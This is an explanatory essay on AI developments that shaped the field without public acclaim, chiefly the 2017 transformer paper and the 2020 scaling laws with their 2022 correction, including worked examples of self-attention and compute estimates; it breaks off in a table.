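# Consequential AI developments that were never hailed as turning points

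## What does it mean for a development to be consequential but not hailed?

Some of the developments that did most to shape today's artificial intelligence (AI) attracted little public notice when they appeared. The best known is a 2017 paper by Google researchers, "Attention Is All You Need", which described the transformer, a design for AI models that processes all parts of a text in parallel. Nearly all large language models (the systems behind chatbots) now use it. In 2020 researchers at the AI company OpenAI published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. In 2024 OpenAI, followed by its rivals, moved to reasoning models, which are language models trained by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering.

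Some AI developments drew wide public attention. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in early 2025 a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused technology shares to fall sharply. If quiet developments changed more than these did, then public attention is a poor guide to where AI is going, and stories about the future in which one dramatic day decides everything may focus on the wrong kind of event. Whether they did change more depends a good deal on what "quiet" and "changed" mean.

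### Hailed by whom?

A development is hailed if people outside its field widely describe it, at the time, as a breakthrough or a turning point. Later fame doesn't count, so the transformer paper's fame today doesn't affect whether it was hailed in 2017. Minor coverage, such as a news item reporting that a company has released a new product, doesn't count either.

At least three audiences might recognise a development: the general press and public, the research field, and the few laboratories that risk large sums on a result. "Never hailed" refers only to the press and public. A paper could be discussed at every conference that year, and a laboratory could commit its whole budget to the result, but the development would still count as never hailed if nobody outside the field noticed.

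Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist who wrote about how scientific communities think, drew similar lines in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he separated the vanguard, meaning the scientists who work on a given problem, from the main body of the discipline, and placed both inside a much larger circle of lay people. Lay people get specialist knowledge only through the specialists, in popular books for example, so it would be unsurprising if they heard last. The fit with AI is loose, because Fleck defined the vanguard by the problem it works on, and the AI laboratories stand out for what they are willing to spend. That difference is useful, because committing a year's worth of computer chips to a paper's conclusions is a much stronger sign of belief than citing the paper, which costs nothing.

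Anyone can check newspaper archives and citation counts for public recognition of a development, but recognition inside a company is much harder for outsiders to see. Companies guard their plans, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the leading models. To date when a company became convinced of something, outsiders usually have to rely on what its staff said afterwards.

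Most research gets no news coverage, even when it is influential. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, matched 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019 against the output of more than 4,300 news outlets. The outlets had covered 3.3% of the articles. They favoured influential work, covering articles in the top tenth by citations 3.8 times as often as the number of such articles alone would predict. Together, these figures imply that only about one in eight highly cited articles got any coverage. An important paper's absence from the news therefore needs no special explanation.

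This is only a rough guide to AI. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and as preprints, which a count of journal articles largely misses, and being mentioned once in a newspaper is far short of being hailed. Social media attention is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that Twitter users had posted 27.5% of the same articles, more than eight times the mainstream share, but they also identified 477,000 scientists among the people posting. A burst of excitement on Twitter may therefore be researchers talking to each other while some of the public follows.

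### Effects through capability and through publicity

A development is consequential if it has a large effect on what AI systems can do, or on what people and institutions do next. The effect can come through capability, when what AI systems can do or what they cost changes, or through publicity, when people notice an event and money, talent, policy or use changes as a result.

Through publicity alone, a spectacular demonstration can shift a great deal of funding even if it teaches engineers nothing new. Sociologists of technology have long argued that expectations affect how technologies develop. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that new technologies get much of their momentum from promises about the future, especially before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but hasn't been shown to be useful. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy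 of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) links the popularity of technological visions, including those about AI, to how institutions direct research and fund innovation, but adds that scholars understand this popularity less well than they understand hype within the research world.

In practice, the two routes overlap, because publicity brings in money, which buys chips, which are used to make better models a year or two later. A reasonable way to sort such cases is to consider what the development's first effect would have been if no outsiders had heard of it. The effect comes through capability if engineers could still have used the development to build something better or cheaper, and through publicity if little would have followed until investors, ministers or customers took notice.

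Scaling laws are hard to classify under this rule because a formula improves a model only when someone acts on it. Builders can use it to get a better model from a given budget, which is an effect through capability. If the same formula helps persuade an investor to increase the budget, that effect is closer to publicity, even if only the people in a boardroom see it.

### Two tests of consequence

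Comparing the world before and after a development is an obvious and simple way to measure its consequences, but it can easily mislead. The comparison might cover what models could do in 2016 and in 2019, what they cost, and who was paying. Nearly every measure of AI has gone up for a decade, so almost any development in that time was followed by a lot of progress, whether or not it caused that progress.

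The harder test is to ask how much would have changed without the development. The economic historian Robert Fogel applied this test to railways in a 1964 book. According to the Nobel Prize press release on his award, he compared the actual American economy with a hypothetical one without railways and found that they were not absolutely necessary to explain the country's development. He concluded that many specific technical changes together explained more than any single great innovation. Joseph Schumpeter and Walt Rostow had credited modern growth to a few great innovations, of which the railway seemed the clearest example.

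Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* explains Fogel's reasoning that the benefit of a new way to move goods depends on what other ways were available, or would have been. Much of the United States is flat and has rivers, so Fogel worked out which canals people would have dug without the railway, and what carrying freight on them would have cost. By this measure, the benefit of the railway is the extra cost of sending the same freight by the next best means. If canals would have been nearly as cheap, the benefit is small, however many trains there were.

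For each AI development, we can ask what would have happened without it. A method may be used in every AI model and still have made little difference, if another group was six months from publishing it or a rival method would have worked nearly as well. The same question applies to publicity, since another chatbot might have caused the same stir.

A turning point is a development without which later events would have been clearly different or would have happened clearly later. This standard is stricter than being consequential because it adds a counterfactual test. A turning point need not be dramatic, and it can even be something that did not happen. For example, the United States did not adopt national health insurance in the 1930s, and that omission shaped the direction of its health policy long afterwards. Nobody can fix in advance how long a delay must be to count as "clearly later",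 and two careful people could disagree about eighteen months, so all but the most lopsided cases require some judgement.

### Technical terms

The transformer is a type of neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. Programmers show the network examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and whenever it makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, mostly to predict the next word.

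A language model's prediction error is called loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Researchers report the average over very many words and word fragments. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1, and one that gives it one in four has a loss of about 1.4. Lower is better, but the loss never reaches zero, because no person or model can fully predict what a writer will put next. The scaling laws of 2020 predict this average loss.

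Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, when the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model. Reasoning models depend on a post-training technique called reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer automatically, so developers can repeat this process many times without a person marking each attempt.

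Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite what most people care about. To find out what a model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Early models all score zero on a very hard benchmark, and new models soon all get nearly full marks on an easy one, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by joining many tests together. Suppose models A and B both took an old exam, and models B and C both took a newer, harder one. B's results then link the other two, although A and C never sat the same test. The formula behind this is short:

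score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and about 88% when α(*C* − *D*) is 2. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values of *C*, *D* and α together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

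The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. The index is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete in tests by the evaluation group METR, measured by how long a human would need.

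The method's most useful feature for finding turning points is that it uses no dates and makes no assumption about training compute. If progress speeds up in some year, the change comes from the scores, not from a trend built into the formula. However, the method reduces ability to one number, so a model that excels in one narrow area can rank low. A developer that tunes its models to popular benchmarks will also look better than it should.

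The ECI compares models. To compare methods, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain, which puts very different improvements on one scale. To calculate it, researchers train a model with the new method and measure its performance. They then estimate how much training compute the old method would need to perform equally well, and divide that by the compute actually used. A gain of 10 means that the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, for example 10^22 operations instead of 10^23.

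Often nobody has run the exact comparison, so researchers settle for a lower bound. Toolformer, a language model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. They also warn that such a figure applies only to the test it came from, because access to a calculator helps with a narrower range of tasks than extra compute, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything.

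The gain can also vary with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. A method might give a gain of a factor of 3 to a university group and a factor of 30 to a company with a thousand times the budget, so either figure would be misleading without the budget.

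Fogel's argument about canals also applies to compute-equivalent gain, which normally compares a new method with the old one as it stood. The measure doesn't account for how researchers would have improved the old method, or what alternatives they would have tried, if the new one had never appeared. A large gain is therefore good evidence that a method was consequential by the before-and-after test, but it is closer to an upper limit on the method's counterfactual effect.

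## How was the transformer paper received in 2017, and what did it change?

By 2017 neural networks were the dominant approach to machine translation. The best systems used an encoder to turn the source sentence into lists of numbers and a decoder to turn those numbers into a sentence in the other language, one word at a time. In most systems, both halves were recurrent networks, often of a 1997 design called long short-term memory (LSTM).

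An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Calculating the hidden state at word 20 requires the hidden state at word 19, so the network has to finish each word before it starts the next.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues wanted to speed up training by removing the need to process each sentence one step at a time. GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications in parallel. An LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Training on many sentences at once helps, but long sentences use a lot of memory, which limits how many fit on a chip.

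Recurrent networks also had a problem with quality. Polosukhin (2017), one of the paper's eight authors, pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the slides for a talk that October, that a recurrent network has to pass everything through one hidden state, including details about nearby words and information about the whole sentence. If the fortieth word depends on the first, the relevant information has to survive 39 updates.

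Researchers already had a partial remedy called attention, which let the decoder look back at every word of the source sentence instead of relying on a single summary. They had nearly always added it to a recurrent network, but the Google team removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Llion Jones, another co-author, recalled at a 2024 panel organised by the chip company NVIDIA that they had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it started getting better.

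### How self-attention works

Self-attention updates the vector (a list of numbers) that represents each word by mixing in information from the other words in the same text. In the standard 2017 version, this vector is 512 numbers long. The model multiplies it by three grids of learned weights to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how much one word draws on another, and values are the information it draws.

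In the sentence "Maria hurt herself", the meaning of "herself" depends on "Maria". In this example, the vectors have only a few numbers each, and the query for "herself" is (1, 2, 0, 1). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real model.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
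| hurt | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The model first takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For "Maria" this is 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 6. The model then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which is √4 = 2 here.

Next, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, giving about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, and divides each by their total, 30.2. Finally, the model adds up the values in proportion to these weights:

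0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) ≈ (7.1, 1.4)

The new vector for "herself" is now mostly information from "Maria". The model does the same for "Maria" and "hurt", using their own queries. Stacking all the queries, keys and values into grids called *Q*, *K* and *V* puts the whole calculation into one line:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Here *d* is the length of each key, which was 64 in the paper. *QK*ᵀ is the grid of dot products between every query and every key, which is 3 × 3 in this example. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of *d*, so long vectors tend to give very large scores. Without the division, softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, and training would stall because small changes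 to the model's weights would have hardly any effect.

No entry in the grid depends on any other, so a GPU can calculate them all at the same time. Any two words are also connected in one step, however far apart they are in the text. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 words has a million pairs. For ordinary sentences, this still took less computation than a recurrent layer.

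The weighted sum would be the same in any word order, so the team added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. They ran eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, called heads, so that the model could track several kinds of relationship at once. With a single head, the model scored 0.9 points lower on a translation test than with the best number of heads. The team stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, with a small conventional network after the attention in each layer.

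The decoder can process every position at once during training because the correct translation is already available, and a mask hides the words each position has yet to predict. A trained transformer still writes its output one word at a time, and Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

### Translation scores and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's output matches translations by people. Their best model's score for English to German is 27.5 in the abstract on the proceedings website but 28.4 in the conference paper itself. Most people today read a later revision of the preprint.

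| Version | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract on the proceedings website | 27.5 | 41.1 |
| Conference paper | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Later preprint text | 28.4 | 41.8 |

The later text still has 41.0 in one passage, although its abstract and its table of results have 41.8.

The best earlier result for English to German was 26.36, from an ensemble (several models working together). The transformer beat it by 2 points according to the conference paper and by about 1 according to the website's abstract. The conference paper's 41.0 for English to French was the best for a single model, but two earlier ensembles had scored 41.16 and 41.29. Only the transformer's later score of 41.8 beats both.

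The savings in compute were more striking than the scores. The big model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which the team estimated at 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The two stronger French ensembles had each used about 50 times as much. A smaller version of the transformer trained for 12 hours and scored 27.3 in German, beating every earlier system with about a twenty-third of the compute used by the best one. But in French it scored 38.1, below every earlier result the team listed.

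### What reviewers and the press made of it

*Attention Is All You Need* appeared as a preprint on 12 June 2017 and had gone through four revisions by 6 December, during that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). The conference published its three reviews of the paper.

The first reviewer of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) called it a clear accept and "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to replicate it. The reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing the model and expected work of this kind to affect language research almost instantly. They found none of the underlying techniques strikingly novel, but credited the team with combining them and working out the details. The reviews on NIPS's page for the paper don't match the stories that sometimes circulate online that the reviewers were hostile or missed the point.

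The second reviewer described the architecture as entirely novel, which can be true even if its parts were familiar. This reviewer put the improvement at about 1 BLEU point, which fits the website's abstract better than the conference paper, so the reviewers may have seen the weaker German result. The requests were routine: a formal definition of the multi-head part, significance tests, and a separate test on long sentences. The third review was short and favourable. Reviewers can revise their comments before publication, so earlier drafts may have been harsher, but the published texts give no sign of this. Niki Parmar, another co-author, later remembered one positive review, one extremely positive one and one that amounted to "this is OK".

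The first reviewer had clearly come across the paper before reviewing it, so the reviews aren't fully independent of the excitement around the preprint. In its opening remarks, NIPS (2017) reported accepting 35% of the papers that reviewers had already seen online, compared with 25% of those that were posted online but that reviewers hadn't seen. It noted that many explanations could account for the difference.

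The NIPS conference treated the paper as good work, but not as the event of the year. It accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions and chose 40 for full talks (orals) and 112 for short ones (spotlights). The event list from NIPS (2017) includes "Attention is All you Need" among the spotlights, which put it in roughly the top 5% of submissions but below the 40 orals. Its poster session drew a crowd and, by the authors' account, was still going when security staff asked them to leave.

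The transformer paper won none of the year's three best-paper awards, which went to a method for games with hidden information, a statistical test for whether data fit a given distribution, and a technique for more reliable optimisation. The first was used in Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. *NIPS 2017* (2017), a blog post on the second day's highlights, called it incredibly impressive. The test-of-time award went to a 2007 paper on speeding up an older family of methods.

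The evidence about press coverage is weaker than the evidence about the conference. Packt Hub's *A paper on a new simple network architecture, the Transformer*, a summary on a website for programmers, introduced the design as a conference paper and explained the problem it addressed, but fell well short of hailing a breakthrough. People believe general newspapers ignored the paper because no examples of coverage are known, and a systematic search of newspaper archives would be a better test.

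Researchers noticed the transformer paper quickly, at least those working on language. Of the three audiences for a new development, only the public seems to have missed it.

### From translation to language models

Within about a year, two groups had used the transformer for something more general than translation. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, which used only the transformer's decoder half. The company trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books, then trained it a little more for each task, such as answering questions. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, had suggested that his colleague Alec Radford build on the transformer.

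Google published BERT that October. It used the encoder half and was trained to fill in words that the researchers had hidden in a text. Because it could use the words on both sides of a gap, BERT was well suited to interpreting text, though not to writing it. Google started using transformers in its translation service in 2018 and BERT in its search engine in 2019.

These were effects through capability, and few of the people typing into Google's search box would have known that anything had changed.

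The paper became more widely known after ChatGPT made people curious about the origins of such systems. In 2023 the Financial Times' *Transformers* credited the eight researchers with revolutionising AI and traced their work to a hallway conversation in early 2017 about improving machine translation. By 2023, according to the article, the design was behind most cutting-edge applications of AI. In March 2024, *8 Google employees invented modern AI. Here's the inside story* (Scire, 2024) recommended a magazine history of the paper to readers of Nieman Lab, a website about journalism.

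In the same month, seven of the eight authors appeared on stage at NVIDIA's annual conference, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told them that everything people were enjoying in AI could be traced back to their work. According to NVIDIA, other researchers had by then cited the paper more than 100,000 times. NVIDIA sells the chips that transformers run on, so Huang wasn't a neutral judge, but by 2024 his view was common.

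At the same event Noam Shazeer, another author of the paper, compared recurrent networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion engines. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but it would have been a pain. His analogy implies that the transformer's contribution was efficiency, which researchers can measure.

### How much more efficient was it?

To measure the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs from scratch on the same web text. The figures here come from the revised version of their 2025 paper. Their transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and their LSTMs had about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They based the LSTM on the best practice from just before the transformer and used a single layer because two-layer versions did worse. For each design, they searched separately for the best learning rate, which sets how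 far training adjusts the weights at each step.

They then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

A small difference in α has a large effect, because the gap between the designs widens as training gets bigger. Suppose an LSTM needs *g* times the compute of a transformer to reach the same loss. Setting the two curves equal gives

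*A*(LSTM) × (*gC*)^(−0.067) = *A*(transformer) × *C*^(−0.093)

and solving for *g* gives

*g* = constant × *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × *C*^0.39

So each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If the two values of α were equal, the exponent would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale.

The measured gains fit this pattern. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both losses are poor by current standards, since a model with a loss of 4.4 typically gives the right word a probability of about one in 80. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

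For 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the estimate is 352. It applies to an early style of transformer whose developers divided compute between model size and data using a 2020 rule. Researchers later corrected that rule, which adds a further factor of 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the transformer itself or from the many later refinements to it. When they reversed four of those refinements in a modern transformer, α barely changed, falling from 0.093 to 0.089. Most of the individual refinements they measured saved less than half the compute. In their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, measured on a scale where each tenfold improvement counts the same.

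The figure of 352 is a rough estimate. All the models had fewer than 30 million weights, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute. The researchers tested their estimate of total progress, normally 3,360-fold, by changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 operations fixed. The estimate then ranged from 485 to 35,860. A harsher test gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. They had also found very little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might have closed some of the gap with transformers.

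Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already produced a much lower estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using published results rather than training new models. They collected results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, and fitted a formula that allowed for each model's size, data and date. The March 2024 version puts the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They equate this to nearly two years of ordinary progress in the field's methods.

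Gundlach and colleagues, however, cite the 2024 paper for a gain of 60. The paper's March version does contain a similar number, 61, but Ho and colleagues attribute it to a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. That study compared the transformer with a 2014 model on a single translation test, so its figure measures a different gain.

The gap between 7.2 and 77 has a lot to do with whether each method lets the transformer's advantage grow with scale. The 2024 formula assumes that the transformer cuts the avoidable loss by the same percentage at every size, 4.6% in the best fit, so its estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25. The later experiments let the two designs improve at different rates, and they did. Those experiments also compared the designs under matched conditions, whereas the 2024 estimate uses published results from teams with different data and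 practices. However, those results include much larger models. A gain of between 10 and 100 at 2017 compute levels seems a fair reading of the two together, though a gain below 10 is still possible.

All of these estimates miss much of the advantage the Google team wanted, because compute-equivalent gain counts arithmetic operations, not the time they take. An LSTM that needed no more operations than a transformer would still train more slowly, because each of its steps depends on the one before. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute. That seems likely, given how much language models grew over the next few years.

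### Could people have seen it in 2017?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that an improvement that grows with scale is hard to recognise early, because it may look modest until someone runs a large experiment. A researcher with a small budget in 2017 might have measured a gain of about 8 and had no reason to expect one in the hundreds. A method that does worse than its rivals in small tests but better in large ones would be even harder to recognise, and most groups would abandon it.

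This explains only part of the transformer's quiet reception, because the gain was already large. It was about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 7.9 at the smallest scale measured. Nobody in 2017 had those exact figures, but a table in the paper showed a better English-to-German translation score than any earlier system's, for a small fraction of the training compute. The first reviewer also noticed that the design improved results on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), an early sign that it was useful beyond translation.

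Researchers couldn't easily see how the advantage would grow with size, since that required training both designs at many sizes and comparing the curves. This may help explain why a conference that rated the paper highly still gave its prizes to others, but it does little to explain the lack of public attention. For a general reader in 2017, the news was that a translation system had gained two points on a technical scale and cost less to train. A more accurate forecast of the savings would probably not have made it a bigger story.

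## What did the 2020 scaling-law results show, and who acted on them?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and reported in a January 2020 preprint, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls along a smooth curve as a model's size, data and training compute grow. If the curve holds, a laboratory can use small training runs to predict how well a larger one will do.

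### What the researchers trained and measured

The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion weights and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers did not count the weights in the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This made their curves tidier but caused problems later.

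They also varied the shape of the models and found that it hardly mattered. A very wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one, the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The amounts of weights, data and compute mattered far more, and each had its own formula:

| What limits the model | Predicted loss | Fall in loss for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 | 16% |
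| Tokens of data (*D*) | (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute in petaflop-days (*C*) | (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 | 11% |

The formulas for weights and data each apply when nothing else is in short supply, and the formula for compute applies when the developer allocates it optimally. All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage.

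A petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, nearly four times what Google's team used for its larger translation model in 2017. With one petaflop-day, the formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10^8)^0.05, or about 2.66. The predicted loss falls to 2.37 with ten petaflop-days and 2.11 with a hundred. At a loss of 2.66, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 14, which rises to about one in 8 at 2.11. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before.

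These returns were poor by most standards but dependable. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation at the upper end. They had no theory to explain the trend, and they admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust the formulas. They also didn't know how much more useful a lower loss would make a model. They compared loss to economic growth, which can rise smoothly without showing which technologies are behind it.

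The team also trained LSTMs, which matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones. This fits the long-standing criticism that recurrent networks lose information from earlier in the text.

### The advice on dividing a budget

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

with *C* now counted in operations. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size, with *N* growing as *C*^0.73 and *D* as *C*^0.27. For a hundred times the compute, that means a model 29 times bigger but only 3.5 times as much data.

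Bigger models learned more from each token, so it was more efficient to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. The researchers estimated that this took 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to its limit.

On a fixed budget, the best model is the one that reaches a given loss fastest, and in these experiments the big models got there in fewer steps. The formulas above can seem to contradict the advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that data has the larger exponent, so ten times the data lowers the loss more than ten times the weights. But each formula describes models that aren't limited by anything else.

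The researchers also pointed out a contradiction in their results. Their formulas showed that, to stop a model from memorising its training text, data had to grow as *C*^0.54, or twelvefold for a hundredfold increase in compute. Under their advice on how to spend that compute, data grew only 3.5-fold. At a large enough scale, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed, so the two could not both hold. The researchers estimated that this conflict would arise at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later, and training it took 3,640 petaflop-days.

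### Who noticed

The scaling paper appeared as a preprint, so it has no published conference reviews like the transformer paper's. The best record of how people viewed it at the time concerns GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that tested its predictions.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes the reception of GPT-3 in May 2020 as muted. OpenAI published no blog post and ran no media campaign, researchers showed little interest, and much of the public discussion was dismissive. Gwern wrote that the announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". The public took some notice later, once OpenAI let a limited number of people try the model.

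In the essay, Gwern argued that the important news was the curve, which showed loss falling predictably as models grew. Gwern had suspected from other large models that returns were starting to shrink, and had expected further growth to be hard to justify once models reached about 100 billion weights. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss still fell roughly as forecast. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern concluded that building models with trillions of weights would be both possible and useful.

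This is one enthusiast's impression, and the page has changed since 2020 (it now links to work from years later), so it isn't a reliable record of opinion at the time. Researchers can't have stayed indifferent for long. That December, the NeurIPS conference gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards, which the transformer paper never received. But the award was for the model, and a preprint about exponents would have interested newspapers much less. If GPT-3's own launch passed quietly, it's hard to believe that the formulas behind it made news in January.

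Gwern misjudged the third audience, the laboratories with money to risk. In the essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Within two years, at least four other developers had trained models of GPT-3's size or larger.

### Did the scaling laws lead to GPT-3?

All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The GPT-3 paper credits two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving and with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size. It also gives the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual.

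However, OpenAI was already making its models larger before it quantified the benefit. GPT-2 was more than ten times bigger than GPT-1. Dario Amodei, who guided the scaling research, has said in interviews that he first noticed bigger models doing better in 2014, when he was working on speech recognition. The publication dates don't show whether the scaling results led to GPT-3, because OpenAI had those results before it published them and GPT-3 must have taken months to prepare.

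OpenAI would probably have built a bigger successor to GPT-2 without the scaling laws, which seem to have mattered more for how much bigger it went in one step. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training it at around $5 million in 2020 money. A jump like that is much easier to approve when a curve has held over many orders of magnitude than when the only argument is that the last model was better than the one before. This account is an inference from documents written by people with a stake in the result, and nobody outside the company can check what its managers would have approved otherwise.

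OpenAI didn't follow its own formula exactly when it built GPT-3. Under the 2020 formula, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have had more than 300 billion weights and trained on about half as many tokens as OpenAI used. OpenAI built a smaller model and trained it for longer, a choice that later research supported.

### The correction

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice on dividing a compute budget was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and used three methods to find the best split.

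In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Very small models did badly because they could hold too little, and very large ones did badly because the budget ran out before they had read enough, so the losses formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

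*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. On a fixed budget, adding 1% to the weights means giving up about 1% of the data. The best split is the point where the gain from one exactly cancels the loss from the other:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

Combining this with *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives *N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and weights and data should grow at the same rate. The fitted formula gave an exponent of 0.46 for weights, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. All three are far below the 0.73 reported in 2020.

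The two rules almost agree for small models. For a run of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, the 2020 fit recommends roughly 1.3 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, which is close to DeepMind's answer. They part ways as the budget grows:

| Budget | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
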